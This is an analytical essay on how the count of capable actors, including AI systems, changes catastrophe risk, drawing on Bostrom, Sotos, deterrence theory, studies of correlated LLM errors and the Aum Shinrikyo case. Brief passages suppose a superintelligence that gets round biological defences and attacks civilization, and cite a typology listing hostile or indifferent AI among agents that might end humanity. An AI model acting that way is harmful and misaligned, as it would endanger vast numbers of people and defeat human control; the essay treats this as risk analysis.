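# How the number of capable AI actors affects the risk of catastrophe

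## What is being counted, and three ways risk can depend on it

Some technologies let a single decision-maker do damage on the scale of a civilization. Nuclear weapons already do, and engineered pathogens and advanced AI systems may eventually do so too. The number of decision-makers with this ability can change. One state had nuclear weapons in 1945 and nine have them today, and a technology that doesn't require enriched uranium could spread much further.

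More capable AI actors could mean a higher risk of catastrophe, since more of them would be able to cause one. But deterrence theory suggests that actors who can all ruin one another may each have reason to hold back. Which effect is larger depends on how each actor's behaviour changes when others appear, and on what is being counted.

Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) argues that some level of technology may devastate civilization by default. It gives a usable threshold for catastrophe: an event at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's people, or a fall of more than half in world GDP that lasts over a decade. At today's population, 15 per cent is about 1.2 billion people. Bostrom deliberately set the threshold below extinction because an event of this size would already justify drastic measures to prevent it.

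A capable actor is a state, firm, group, person or AI system that can cause such a catastrophe by its own decision. Owning a blueprint is not enough. In *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, the physician Sotos (2017) counted only those with the "full stack", meaning that they can make or obtain the weapon and deliver it in sufficient quantity. By that test, he counted about two nuclear actors, the leaders of the United States and Russia, although nine states own warheads. (His threshold was the end of technical civilization, which is higher than Bostrom's, so a count at Bostrom's threshold might well exceed two.) Defence also matters, because a vaccine that reliably stops a pathogen removes from the count everyone who could have released it.

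### Deterrence and the advantage of going first

Deterrence means preventing an attack by threatening a response that would harm the attacker more than the attack would benefit it. A 1964 U.S. Naval Institute article emphasized the enemy's belief that a response will come, and his resulting decision that attacking is not worth the risk. So deterrence can fail against someone who doubts the threat, and it fails against an undeterrable actor, one that has nothing to lose or wants the destruction. Bostrom calls people who would destroy civilization even at great harm to themselves the "apocalyptic residual".

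A state can also have weapons without being able to retaliate with them. Deterrence depends on second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate after absorbing an attack. *The Delicate Balance of Terror* (Wohlstetter, 1958) says this takes a force that its owner can afford and run safely in peacetime, and that can survive the first blow, receive the order, reach enemy territory, get through the defences and still destroy its target. Wohlstetter was arguing against the common view that a handful of hydrogen bombs would deter anybody. The journalist Richard Rovere, for example, had written that ten bombs on ten obsolete bombers would make aggression folly even for an enemy with ten thousand missiles. Wohlstetter answered that the ten bombers would be targets, and he put the odds of a given bomber surviving at around one in a million, even with each one at a separate, heavily sheltered base.

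A lack of second-strike capability creates a first-strike incentive, which is the advantage an actor expects from attacking before it is attacked. Bostrom imagines a Cold War in which submarines were easy to track and missile launches were hard to detect. Whichever side fired first would have survived more or less intact, and each side would have known that the other knew this. In that world, actors with ordinary motives could start a war. The effect of an extra actor on risk therefore depends on whether its arsenal is vulnerable or secure.

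### Three forms

Write n for the number of capable actors. In the simplest form each actor carries its own annual risk p of causing a catastrophe, whatever the others do. The chance that none of them does so in a given year is (1 − p)^n, and total risk is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

If p is 1 per cent, the total risk is 2.0 per cent a year with two actors, 9.6 per cent with ten and 63 per cent with a hundred. The total grows almost in proportion to the number of actors at first, then more slowly, because a probability cannot exceed 1. Sotos's model extends this calculation over time, so that civilization survives y years with probability (1 − P)^(Ny), where N is the number of actors and P is each actor's annual risk. For a given P, the result depends only on the product of N and y, so ten actors over a decade carry the same 63 per cent risk as a hundred actors in one year.

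Real actors differ in p. Sotos (2021), in *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence*, handles this by counting an actor three times as dangerous as the rest as three actors, which is accurate as long as no actor's annual risk exceeds about 10 per cent. Because actors differ, their number alone doesn't determine the total risk. If ninety-nine actors each have a risk of 0.01 per cent and one has a risk of 10 per cent, the total is 10.9 per cent, and nearly all of it comes from that one actor.

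In the second form the danger lies between actors. Each dyad, or pair, carries an annual risk q of a catastrophic conflict. Since n actors form n(n − 1)/2 dyads, total risk is

1 − (1 − q)^(n(n − 1)/2).

If q is 0.1 per cent, a tenth of the earlier figure, two actors make one dyad and a risk of 0.1 per cent, ten make 45 dyads and a risk of 4.4 per cent, and a hundred make 4,950 dyads and a risk of 99 per cent. With two actors, the risk under the second form is about a twentieth of the risk under the first, but from 22 actors onward it is higher.

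That steepness depends on the strong assumption that every newcomer is a possible enemy of everyone already there, and to the same degree. Clauset (2019), in *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars*, objects to dividing the number of wars by the number of pairs of states because this treats pairs as if they generated wars independently and with equal probability, and considerable evidence indicates that they do not. Most pairs of states have no quarrel and lack the reach to fight over one. If each actor has only two serious rivals, however many others exist, a hundred actors form a hundred dangerous pairs. Total risk is then 9.5 per cent, and it again grows roughly in proportion to the number of actors.

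In the third form, p or q itself changes with n because actors react to each other. They may deter or restrain one another, or watch one another closely enough to stop an attack in preparation. They may also copy one another. Bostrom expects that after a first nuclear attack by a private individual, more people would try it because the idea would be so prominent. Where arsenals are vulnerable, each new rival might strike first, which gives the others a reason to strike before it does.

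If p falls as 1/n, total risk stays almost constant, going from 1 per cent with a single actor to 0.995 per cent with a hundred. Extra actors increase total risk if p falls more slowly than 1/n and reduce it if p falls faster. For dyads, q has to fall faster, roughly as 1/n², to keep the total flat.

| Assumption | n = 2 | n = 10 | n = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each actor 1%, independent | 2.0% | 9.6% | 63% |
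| Each dyad 0.1%, independent | 0.1% | 4.4% | 99% |
| Each actor 1%, perfectly correlated | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Each actor 1%/n, independent | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| Each dyad 0.2%/n, independent | 0.1% | 0.9% | 9.4% |

The fact that actors restrain each other does not by itself show that more actors are safe. The restraint has to grow quickly enough, and people who make this argument rarely say how quickly. The forms are also hard to distinguish using only the total risk. The second form is algebraically the same as the first if each actor's own risk grows with n as about q(n − 1)/2, so a steep rise could come from quarrels between pairs or from copying among individuals who have no quarrel with each other. Distinguishing these causes requires evidence about how the risk arises.

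### Independence, and why AI instances are not actors

All this arithmetic multiplies probabilities, which is valid only if the actors are independent, meaning that their decisions to attack share no common cause. Sotos states this assumption explicitly. Without it, the first form can fail. If actors are perfectly correlated, so that in any year either all of them attack or none does, total risk stays at 1 per cent however many there are.

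An instance is one running copy of an AI model, and a company can run many instances from the same trained parameters. A flaw in training that would lead one instance to attack in some situation would probably lead the others to do the same.

There is some measurement of how far such copies think alike, though on a much tamer task. Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, had ten copies of a small Meta model, Llama 3.1 8B, trade in a simulated prediction market on questions with two possible answers. The copies' errors correlated at about 0.70. For N forecasters with error correlation ρ, the effective number of independent ones is

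N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ),

which gives about 1.4 for these ten. More copies do not help: the formula has a ceiling of 1/ρ, and the measured value stayed between 1.4 and 1.5 from five copies to forty. Across four model families the correlation was 0.40, which makes ten agents worth about 2.2.

Putting 1.4 into the first form in place of n would be a mistake, because the formula describes how much information an average of many forecasts contains. The risk of catastrophe depends on the chance that at least one actor attacks, which pairwise correlation does not determine. Suppose that each of a hundred actors has a 1 per cent risk of attacking in any year. In seven years out of ten, on average, they all follow one shared impulse, and in the other three each decides independently. The correlation between any two actors is then 0.7. The total risk is about 20 per cent a year, nearly all of it from the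 years when actors decide independently, whereas using the effective number would give 1.4 per cent.

Models from different developers are not fully independent either. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared over 350 models and found that, on one dataset, when two models both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time, compared with a third expected by chance. The overlap was larger for models from the same company. It was also larger for more accurate models, which is concerning because capable AI actors would presumably run on accurate models. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini over 568 questions.

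That last figure probably overstates the likeness. Two forecasters who answered "50 per cent" to everything would have perfectly correlated errors, because both would miss by the same amount on every event. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) argues that any claim of excess agreement depends on the baseline, and that models can look dependent merely because some questions are hard for everyone. Kim and colleagues' measure is less exposed to this problem because it is based on which wrong answer the models pick. None of these studies measured decisions to attack anybody.

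Instructions can also make copies of a model behave differently. When Begin and colleagues told some copies to bet against the truth, the errors of those copies correlated with the honest ones' at −0.33, even though the parameters were identical. For an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download and run, this suggests counting the people who give the orders. A thousand users with a thousand purposes could be close to a thousand actors, if the model obeys them and is able enough to make each of them capable. A million instances under one operator are closer to one actor. Actors who look separate can also count as fewer than they appear. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) credits Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) with the formal result that decision-makers who adopt the same scoring rule acquire correlated failures. Two governments that relied on one model to judge whether an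 attack was under way would have that problem, even though any list of states would count them as two.

### How often, and how bad

Correlation also changes how attacks are spread across years. A hundred actors, each with a 1 per cent chance of attacking in a given year, produce one attack a year on average, whether or not they are correlated. If they are independent, the attacks are scattered over most years. If they are perfectly correlated, a typical century has a hundred attacks in one year and none in the other ninety-nine. If a single attack is enough for catastrophe, the correlated world is far safer. If catastrophe takes five attacks in the same year, the independent world is safer, with a yearly risk of 0.3 per cent against 1 per cent. Bostrom's thought experiment of nuclear bombs that anyone could build at home also requires many attacks. Each bomb destroys one city, so civilization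 falls only because hundreds of people each use one, and strictly none of them is a capable actor alone.

The record of wars shows the same gap between frequency and severity. *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars* (Clauset, Walter and colleagues, 2025) points out that one war with 500,000 deaths is plainly worse than ten with 5,000 each, although a count of wars would rank the ten as worse. The median interstate war since 1823 caused about 7,900 battle deaths. The Second World War caused 16.6 million, roughly two thousand times as many, but that is still just over 1 per cent of the deaths that Bostrom's threshold would require today. No war on record has been a catastrophe of that size, so any estimate based on wars has to extrapolate far beyond the data.

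The annual chance of catastrophe from war is roughly the rate at which wars begin multiplied by the share that grow past the threshold, and extra actors can push those two numbers in opposite directions. If the spread of nuclear weapons halved the rate of war but tripled the share of wars that became catastrophic, the risk of catastrophe would rise by half even though there were fewer wars. Clauset and colleagues find that the largest wars become so large because fighting intensifies from one year to the next, and that long duration or a violent start cannot account for their size. An additional actor might therefore raise the risk by joining a war that others began, though data on yearly battle deaths cannot isolate that effect.

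## Bostrom's vulnerable world and Sotos's estimate of how long civilization lasts

Adding capable actors most clearly raises the risk when each could cause a catastrophe alone and a few would want to. Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis describes that situation, and Sotos's model quantifies it. LessWrong, a forum and wiki, traces the worry to a 1945 speech in which Bertrand Russell asked the House of Lords whether a scientific society could continue to exist or must destroy itself.

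Bostrom pictures invention as drawing balls from an urn. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it, and nobody can put a ball back. The vulnerable world hypothesis is the claim that the urn holds at least one. In its exact form, it states that if technological development continues, humanity will at some point attain a set of capabilities that make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless civilization has sufficiently left the "semi-anarchic default condition". That condition has three features:

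- States have a limited capacity for preventive policing. They cannot watch and intercept people reliably enough to make it virtually impossible for an individual or small group to break the law, even in ways that over 99 per cent of the population strongly oppose.
- The world has a limited capacity for global governance, with no reliable way to solve coordination problems when vital security interests are at stake.
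- Motives are diverse. Many actors are largely self-interested, and a few belong to the apocalyptic residual, who would destroy civilization even at high cost to themselves.

Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. Even if it is true, the world could survive by changing one of these features in time.

### Easy nukes

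Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. A bomb turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. Bostrom asks what would have happened if a sheet of glass, a metal object and a battery had been enough.

A government that understood the danger could try to ban nuclear physics. It would have to close university departments without saying why, and some of the dismissed physicists would eventually work out the reason. Scientists abroad would discover the secret anyway. The government could instead confiscate the ingredients, but metal is everywhere, and pieces of glass would remain for decades. In Bostrom's optimistic scenario, attackers destroy many cities and people abandon others, while the survivors live under constant surveillance and anyone who owns forbidden materials is executed on the spot. In the pessimistic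 scenario, societies break up into factions that fight civil wars with nuclear weapons.

The thought experiment changes only a fact of physics and leaves the people and institutions of the 1930s and 1940s as they were. The world's survival since then is therefore poor evidence that its institutions could handle a weapon that is easier to make.

### When numbers matter and when incentives do

Bostrom calls easy nukes a Type-1 vulnerability, meaning a technology so destructive and so easy to use that the apocalyptic residual makes devastation extremely likely. Ease and destructiveness can substitute for each other. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one bulky bomb of a few kilotons, most cities would probably escape destruction. But if the same team could spend the year making a pathogen that kills billions from a single release, he thinks civilization would probably fall within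 a few years.

The number of empowered people is decisive because the residual is a small fraction of any population. Bostrom finds it plausible that the residual includes more than one person in a million. Groups such as the Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo offer some evidence on its size. If it were exactly one in a million, nine people picked at random would almost certainly include no member. A million people would have a 63 per cent chance of including at least one, and three million would have a 95 per cent chance.

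A Type-2a vulnerability can exist without such people, because powerful actors have both the means to devastate civilization and incentives to use them, as in the imagined Cold War with trackable submarines. Two actors are enough. Bostrom points out that having a handful of actors able to launch a first strike would not be very alarming if only one in a million such actors would choose to. It becomes alarming when fear of the other side's strike would lead an ordinary leader to strike first. Changing a few minds could help a great deal in that case, though it would achieve almost nothing against a Type-1 vulnerability. Bostrom remarks that the danger would shrink if the rivals felt about each other as Finland and Sweden do.

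Bostrom's other two types are harder to analyze by counting capable actors. In Type-2b, a great many people each do slight damage that together is devastating, as with a much worse version of global warming, but none of them is a capable actor. Type-0 is an unforeseen accident. Castle Bravo, a 1954 American bomb test, yielded 15 megatons instead of the 6 its designers had calculated, and a comparable mistake about a worse hazard could have been catastrophic. Caution by the first developer would reduce the risk of a Type-0 accident only if less cautious developers did not rush to follow.

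Bostrom also suggests that halving the apocalyptic residual might cut Type-1 risk by only 5 or 10 per cent. He reasons that nobody knows how many attackers a future technology would require, and that each order of magnitude is about equally likely. If the number required could be anywhere from one to ten thousand, the range spans four orders of magnitude. Halving the residual lowers the number of available attackers by 0.30 of an order of magnitude, which is 7.5 per cent of that range.

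The same reasoning applies to the number of capable people, since the number of attackers depends on how many people are capable and what share of them would attack. On these assumptions, risk grows with the logarithm of the number of actors, so each doubling adds the same modest amount. If one attack were always enough to cause a catastrophe, risk would rise much faster, nearly in proportion to the number of actors.

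### Sotos's median lifetime

Sotos does assume that one attack is enough. Setting his formula for the chance of surviving y years, (1 − P)^(Ny), to one half and solving for y gives the median lifetime of a civilization with N capable actors, each with an annual risk P:

ln(0.5) / (N ln(1 − P)), which for small P is about 0.69/(NP).

With 3,000 capable molecular biologists and P at one in a million a year, civilization's median lifespan is 231 years, and with 30,000 it is 23 years. A planner might care more about the early years. In the 231-year case, the chance that civilization has ended reaches 1 per cent after a little over three years and 5 per cent after 17.

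The result depends heavily on who counts as capable. For biological weapons, Sotos (2021) tried several proxies for the number of capable actors. One was the number of people who had written at least five scientific articles on genetic techniques between 2008 and 2015. The others were the numbers of people and families rich enough to pay for a weapons programme, at three assumed prices. P is the same for every proxy in the table.

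| Who counts as capable | N | Median lifetime |
|---|---|---|
| Can spend $50 billion | about 24 | about 29,000 years |
| Can spend $10 billion | 228 | about 3,000 years |
| Can spend $1 billion | 2,755 | 251 years |
| Five or more articles on genetic techniques | about 180,000 | 3.8 years |

The last row already looks doubtful. If 180,000 people had been capable since the end of 2015, each with that P, civilization would have had only about a 14 per cent chance of lasting until now. Either far fewer people are capable or P is lower. Sotos has no data on P but suspects that one in a million is too low for people who really know how to end civilization.

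### What one superintelligence adds

Sotos then uses the model to argue that superintelligence, meaning an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in nearly every domain, is a secondary concern. An isolated intelligence can hurt nobody. It does harm through what he calls peripheral systems, such as weapons and laboratories, and people already control dangerous ones. So he treats a new superintelligence as one more entity able to end civilization, which raises N to N + 1. If it has the same P as everyone else, the median lifetime falls by

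ln 2/(NP) − ln 2/((N + 1)P) = ln 2/(N(N + 1)P).

For N = 3,000, this is 231 years divided by 3,001, or 28 days. For N = 30,000, it is 23 years divided by 30,001, or under 7 hours. Increasing the number of people tenfold makes the loss about a hundred times smaller, because the loss is roughly proportional to 1/N².

A superintelligence might be more dangerous than a biologist. Sotos counts an actor with k times the ordinary P as k ordinary actors. This works because ln(1 − P) is close to −P when P is small, so the actors' annual risks add up. Adding a superintelligence 100 times as dangerous as a biologist to a group of 3,000 biologists therefore has the same effect as adding 100 biologists, and the median falls from 231 years to 224.

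If a superintelligence is as dangerous as k biologists, adding it to a world with N biologists cuts civilization's median lifetime by a fraction k/(N + k), so it adds little risk only if k is small compared with N. With 3,000 biologists, it would halve the median lifetime if k were also 3,000, which corresponds to an annual risk of 0.3 per cent. Most people who worry about superintelligence have a risk at least that high in mind. Sotos considers a risk of 5 per cent a year, equivalent to 50,000 biologists, which reduces the median from 231 years to about 13. A single human actor could also account for most of the total risk. Sotos calculates that if one of the 2,755 billionaires and families had a 15 per cent annual chance of ending civilization, the median would fall from 251 years to 4.2.

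He replies to the case of 50,000 that a world with that many capable humans is more likely than software that wants to kill everyone, and will come sooner. That may be true, but it is a forecast, and the formula does not support it.

The loss is also small because the world was already so dangerous. With only two capable actors at the same P, adding a superintelligence as the third would cut the median from about 347,000 years to 231,000. That is a loss of about 116,000 years instead of 28 days, although the superintelligence adds the same one-in-a-million annual risk in both cases. This complicates Sotos's advice to deal with biology first. If vaccines and controls reduced the number of capable people from 3,000 to 30, a superintelligence that could get round those defenses would shorten the median by 745 years, so success against the biological threat would make superintelligence more important.

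### Testing the other assumptions

Sotos assumes that an attack, once triggered, always succeeds. If only one attack in ten worked, every estimated lifetime would be ten times longer, and a superintelligence would still shorten it by the same fraction, provided its attacks failed as often as people's. But P combines the chance of trying with the chance of succeeding, and a superintelligence would presumably succeed more often. If human attacks worked one time in a thousand and the superintelligence's always did, a superintelligence as willing to attack as one biologist would add as much risk as a thousand biologists and shorten the median lifetime by a quarter.

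The estimate also depends on whether the actors are independent. If one shared cause made all 3,000 people attack together or not at all, they would count as a single actor, and civilization's median lifetime would be about 693,000 years. Adding one independent superintelligence would halve that lifetime.

Sotos recognizes that N and P will change over time, and in an extension of his model, growth of 2 per cent a year in the number of capable people shortens the median lifetime from 231 years to 86. He also claims that replacing the single value of P with a probability distribution can only shorten the predicted lifetime, and that his figures are therefore a best case. This is true when P varies between actors, since one actor certain to attack ends civilization at once, but not when everyone shares the same uncertain P. If that shared value is equally likely to be zero or two in a million,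 the average is still one in a million, but the chance of surviving 231 years rises from 50 per cent to 62.5 per cent.

The assumption that defence and policing never improve contributes most to the grim long-run outlook. If the combined risk from the same 3,000 people starts at 0.3 per cent a year and falls by 1 per cent of its value annually, civilization has a 74 per cent chance of never ending in this way, and its median lifetime is no longer finite. Sotos expects defence to lag because a pathogen can spread before anyone develops a countermeasure, and because an attacker picks one method while defenders must prepare for all of them. These are good reasons to expect a lag, but defence can still improve while it lags.

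The conclusion that a superintelligence adds little rests on two other assumptions, that its P is close to a biologist's and that it adds only itself to N. The second is more doubtful. If a superintelligence also made 27,000 other people capable, N would go from 3,000 to 30,000, and the loss would be 208 years instead of 28 days. Sotos recognizes this effect but attributes it to "savants", programs that far exceed people in only one or a few domains. He ranks savants for biology as the most dangerous software, and argues that they must arrive before a superintelligence because it needs their abilities as components. On his account, then, the damage will already have happened by the time a superintelligence arrives. But if one general system supplies the biological help and later becomes a superintelligence, the distinction between savants and superintelligence matters much less.

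A superintelligence could also lengthen civilization's lifespan, because N depends on defence. If it helped to cut the number of people capable of ending civilization from 3,000 to 300, the median lifespan would rise to about 2,300 years. Sotos dismisses the idea of building one to protect humanity as "the pinnacle of hubris", but his model cannot show whether doing so is feasible.

### Does wide diffusion lead to a vulnerable world?

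Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, doubted that technology is making the world more vulnerable in this way, and warned against relying too heavily on governance. Kembery (2024), in *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation*, accepts that dangerous abilities may spread but argues that this is unlikely to produce a vulnerable world. He expects powerful AI to move beyond the largest companies through smaller models, openly published weights and cheap ways of improving old models. He thinks this process resembles climate change more than the atomic bomb, because risk would build up gradually through many people's decisions, so developers and the public could change course along the way.

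A gradual spread leaves time to respond, and the 74 per cent figure above shows how much a steady response could achieve. But Bostrom's hypothesis does not depend on speed. Capabilities that spread over thirty years could still be fatal if policing and governance stayed as they are. Kembery also gives some evidence against his own optimism. He cites a projection from the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, that the cost of training a model to a given level of ability falls about a thousandfold in five years. He also stresses that nobody can recall published weights, so N could rise gradually and be hard to reduce. He concedes that if people could get dangerous abilities from small enough models, governments would have the impossible job of regulating nearly every device as powerful as a smartphone.

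His case is strongest where an ability remains expensive or depends on information that only a few developers hold, because restricting access can then keep N low without near-universal surveillance.

### Policing, global governance and what they cost

Bostrom considers remedies that would keep the semi-anarchic default condition in place and finds none of them sufficient. Halting technology would cause permanent stagnation, which he considers an existential catastrophe. He does favour slowing dangerous technologies relative to protective ones, for example by discouraging research into enriching uranium with lasers. Threats of punishment would not deter the apocalyptic residual, even if the police caught every culprit. The two general remedies that remain both require leaving the semi-anarchic default condition.

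Bostrom proposes extremely effective preventive policing against Type-1 vulnerabilities. He illustrates this with a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everybody wears a tag with cameras and microphones. AI classifies what the wearer is doing, and officers review anything suspicious and can send police. He estimates that this would cost $140 per person a year, less than 1 per cent of world GDP.

Sotos's model shows how reliable such policing would have to be. In one scenario, hospitals employ about a million people who might engineer viruses for cancer patients. If P is one in a million, they would make one civilization-ending attempt a year on average. To raise civilization's median lifetime to 1,000 years, police would have to stop 99.93 per cent of attempts. If a country with 1 per cent of those people refused to monitor them, the median could not exceed about 69 years, even with perfect policing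 elsewhere. That is why Bostrom thinks some Type-1 vulnerabilities require global governance too.

Bostrom's main remedy for Type-2a vulnerabilities is global governance. A world authority could order every state to dismantle its nuclear weapons and inspect each state for compliance, or it could keep its own arsenal against anyone who cheated. He notes that, in theory, a single superpower dominant enough to impose a solution would also work, whether or not it was legitimate.

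Bostrom lists the dangers of surveillance and world government but does not try to weigh them against the benefits. Surveillance could protect a despot from rebellion, and it could let an intolerant majority find dissenters wherever they hide. He expects that after a few cities had been destroyed, the public might support locking up a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. A world government would be a single point of failure, because if a harmful ideology captured it, no rival state would be left to show that things could be better. The two remedies can also work against each other. The bloodiest wars between states depended on governments that could tax, conscript and persuade their own people effectively, so stronger control over individuals might make states more dangerous to one another.

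Waiting for a clear threat before building a surveillance system would avoid some of these drawbacks, but the system would take years to build, and a dangerous discovery might leave only hours or days to respond. Bostrom therefore considers building one in advance and leaving it mostly unused. He calls this "turnkey totalitarianism" and accepts that it carries a risk even if nobody intends to activate the system. The system could be designed to require the consent of several independent parties before anyone can use it, though he leaves open how likely this safeguard is to work.

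## Aum Shinrikyo and actors that threats cannot stop

The apocalyptic residual becomes dangerous only when some of its members acquire the means to cause a catastrophe. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese sect, is the best-documented group that tried. It wanted to hasten the end of the world, and it had money, trained scientists and about five years. *オウム真理教* (Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, 2012), the Japanese second edition of a Center for a New American Security study, reconstructs the sect's weapons programmes largely from interviews and correspondence with former leaders, several of them on death row.

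### From a yoga school to the Tokyo subway

Shoko Asahara, a partly blind acupuncturist, opened a yoga school in Tokyo in 1984. He came to teach that a world catastrophe was near and that 30,000 monks and nuns could avert it, but he had only 390 at the end of 1989. Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* traces how the prophecy changed. At first Aum would prevent the apocalypse, then only its members would survive it, and finally Aum ought to bring it about. The last change followed the parliamentary election of February 1990, in which Aum ran 25 candidates and spent about $7 million on them. Asahara had decided before the campaign that defeat would be a divine sign to go ahead with destruction, and he won 1,783 votes out of roughly half a million.

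By 1995 Aum had about 10,000 members in Japan and some two dozen properties. Its assets were reportedly worth more than $1 billion (Los Angeles Times, 2001). Its leaders included graduates in physics, medicine and chemistry. About a hundred members helped build and run its chemical plant, which cost an estimated $30 million, but only a dozen or so insiders carried out the attacks.

Aum's biological attacks all failed. Between March and July 1990 it released what it believed was botulinum toxin 20 to 40 times. Nobody fell ill and the authorities noticed nothing. Its attempts with anthrax in 1993 mainly led neighbours to complain about the smell. Its attacks with sarin, a nerve agent, did kill people. In June 1994 an attack in the city of Matsumoto, aimed at judges in a lawsuit involving the sect, killed eight people and injured about 200, though the judges survived. On 20 March 1995 five members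 released sarin on the Tokyo subway and killed 13 people. The official count of injured exceeds 6,000, but it includes most of those who sought compensation, and Danzig and colleagues think a few hundred suffered serious physical injury.

Aum was never close to being a capable actor by Bostrom's threshold of about 1.2 billion deaths. Bleek thinks the most likely reason for its biological failures is that it never obtained a dangerous form of either organism. Danzig and colleagues also blame the way Aum worked. Secrecy confined the programme to trusted insiders, whom Asahara had promoted for their devotion. The head of biology had trained on viruses but was working with bacteria, and his religious standing and success at raising money protected his programme through repeated failure. Members went on to mass production without checking that the product worked, and they could not easily get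 a second opinion from outsiders. Inexperience was also a bigger handicap in biology than in chemistry. According to CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011), Danzig said at the launch of the study's first edition that growing bacteria takes a "hands-on feel", whereas a trained chemist can follow a recipe.

Observers have drawn opposite lessons from this. Rosenau (2001), in *Aum Shinrikyo's Biological Weapons Program*, took the failure of such a rich and motivated group as a sign that mass-casualty bioterrorism is very demanding. Danzig and colleagues were more struck by the group's persistence. Aum wasted money, had accidents and chased science-fiction weapons, but it still produced a working nerve agent. One insider believed the group would have reached mass production with a few more years. Both lessons fit the facts, since Aum was bad at developing weapons but was improving.

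### When a threat works

Suppose an attack is worth G to the attacker, the punishment would cost it L, and q is the chance that the punishment follows. A threat of punishment deters the attacker if

qL > G.

Deterrence can fail on any of the three terms. An attacker who wants destruction for its own sake may value G so highly that no punishment outweighs it, or may count the retaliation as part of the gain. A group with no territory or assets has little that retaliation can destroy, so L is small. If an attacker expects to stay hidden, q is small.

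Threats also fail against a leader who will lose everything anyway. What matters to him is how much an attack *adds* to his expected loss. If r is the chance that he suffers the same loss without attacking, the condition becomes

(q − r)L > G.

Suppose a leader's loss from ruin, L, is 100, and his chance of ruin if he attacks, q, is 95 per cent. If he is secure, so that his chance of ruin without attacking, r, is zero, an attack adds 95 to his expected loss. If r is already 90 per cent, an attack adds only 5, and any gain worth more than that makes it attractive. If attacking improves his odds of survival, so that q is below r, he would attack even for no other gain.

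Political scientists call this gambling for resurrection. Downs and Rocke (1994), in *Conflict, Agency, and Gambling for Resurrection*, applied it to leaders who are losing a war. A leader can lose office only once, so a worse defeat hurts him little more than a mild one, while a lucky turn might save him. Goemans (2000), in *War and Punishment*, argued that the danger depends on the regime. Democratic leaders who lose a war usually keep their lives and liberty, and highly repressive dictators can often survive a modest defeat. Leaders in between may face prison, exile or death after even a modest defeat, so they fight on for a victory large enough to rescue them. Germany in the First World War was his main case. These leaders need not want destruction, and threats could have deterred most of them before their position collapsed. The number of undeterrable actors can therefore rise in a crisis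 even if no new actor acquires a weapon.

Aum is a less clear example of an actor that threats cannot stop than its reputation suggests. It wanted a catastrophe, but it also had a great deal to lose, and it may never have faced a serious threat. Danzig and colleagues found no sign that the prospect of punishment weakened its commitment to chemical and biological weapons, but they leave open whether this was because of religious conviction or because the police were so lax. In 1989, members murdered a lawyer who was investigating the sect, along with his wife and baby son. They left an Aum badge at the scene, and the police did little about it. Analysts told the Los Angeles Times that each crime emboldened Asahara.

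By the end, Aum's leaders had little left to lose. A few days after the lawyer's murder, an aide read the criminal law aloud to the killers. The penalty was death, so further killings could hardly make their punishment worse. In March 1995 Aum learned that the police were about to raid it, and the threat of arrest led it to bring the subway attack forward. Its leaders planned the attack on 18 March, and Aum struck lines serving police headquarters on the 20th, two days before the date set for the raid. Danzig and colleagues think that Asahara hoped to fulfil his prophecy and open the way to seizing power.

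It had also made the attack weaker. Aum had destroyed its stock of sarin in January, after newspapers reported traces of the chemical near its compound, and the batch it used in March was impure and made in a hurry. In 1990 the arrest of three leaders over a land deal had frightened the group into dismantling its laboratories, although the police didn't know about them. So an actor that punishment doesn't deter may still respond to obstruction by hiding and delaying, or attacking before it is ready.

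### Motive multiplied by capability

*Who would destroy the world?* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2016) compares two imaginary worlds. In world A, nearly every citizen has access to many kinds of world-destroying weapon. In world B, a quarter of the population has access to one such weapon. World B is safer if people in both worlds are equally willing to use the weapons. But if nobody in world A would ever use one and somebody in world B would, world A is safer.

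The expected number of capable actors that threats cannot stop is N × u, where N is the number of capable actors and u is the share of them that are undeterrable. Nobody has measured u, but suppose it is one in 10,000. If actors are independent, the chance that at least one capable actor is undeterrable is 1 − (1 − u)^N, or 1 − 0.9999^N.

| Capable groups | Expected number undeterrable | Chance of at least one |
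|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.001 | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 9.5% |
| 100,000 | 10 | over 99.99% |

At 100,000 groups the chance is close to 100%, and adding more groups mainly increases the number of undeterrable groups that somebody has to stop. Halving u would make little practical difference with 10 capable groups, because the chance is already so low, or with 100,000, because five undeterrable groups would remain. In between, it would nearly halve the risk.

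Attempts to count these actors have mostly produced lists of motives. *Introducing the Subfield of Agential Riskology*, an early IEET typology by the philosopher Torres, lists at least four kinds of agent that might want to kill off humanity or permanently disable civilization. The first is an AI, which could be hostile to people or merely indifferent to them. *Maniacs, Misanthropes, and Omnicidal Terrorists* (Torres 2023) gives historical examples for each category and recommends combining the typology with Luke Kemp's idea of "Agents of Doom", those who would be most responsible if a catastrophe happened. Adding Kemp's idea is a useful correction because a catastrophe can happen without anyone wanting it.

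Kallenborn and Ackerman (2023), in *Existential Terrorism*, describe three ideologies that could lead a group to seek the end of humanity or of civilization:

- Cathartic utopianism holds that a corrupt world must perish so that a better one can replace it. Aum belongs here. Only believers who think they must do the destroying themselves are dangerous, since the rest just prepare and wait.
- Extreme environmentalism would remove humanity, or at least industrial civilization, for the sake of other species.
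- Strong negative utilitarianism aims only to minimize suffering, which could seem to justify ending all life. Kallenborn and Ackerman know of no violent group that has explicitly adopted it.

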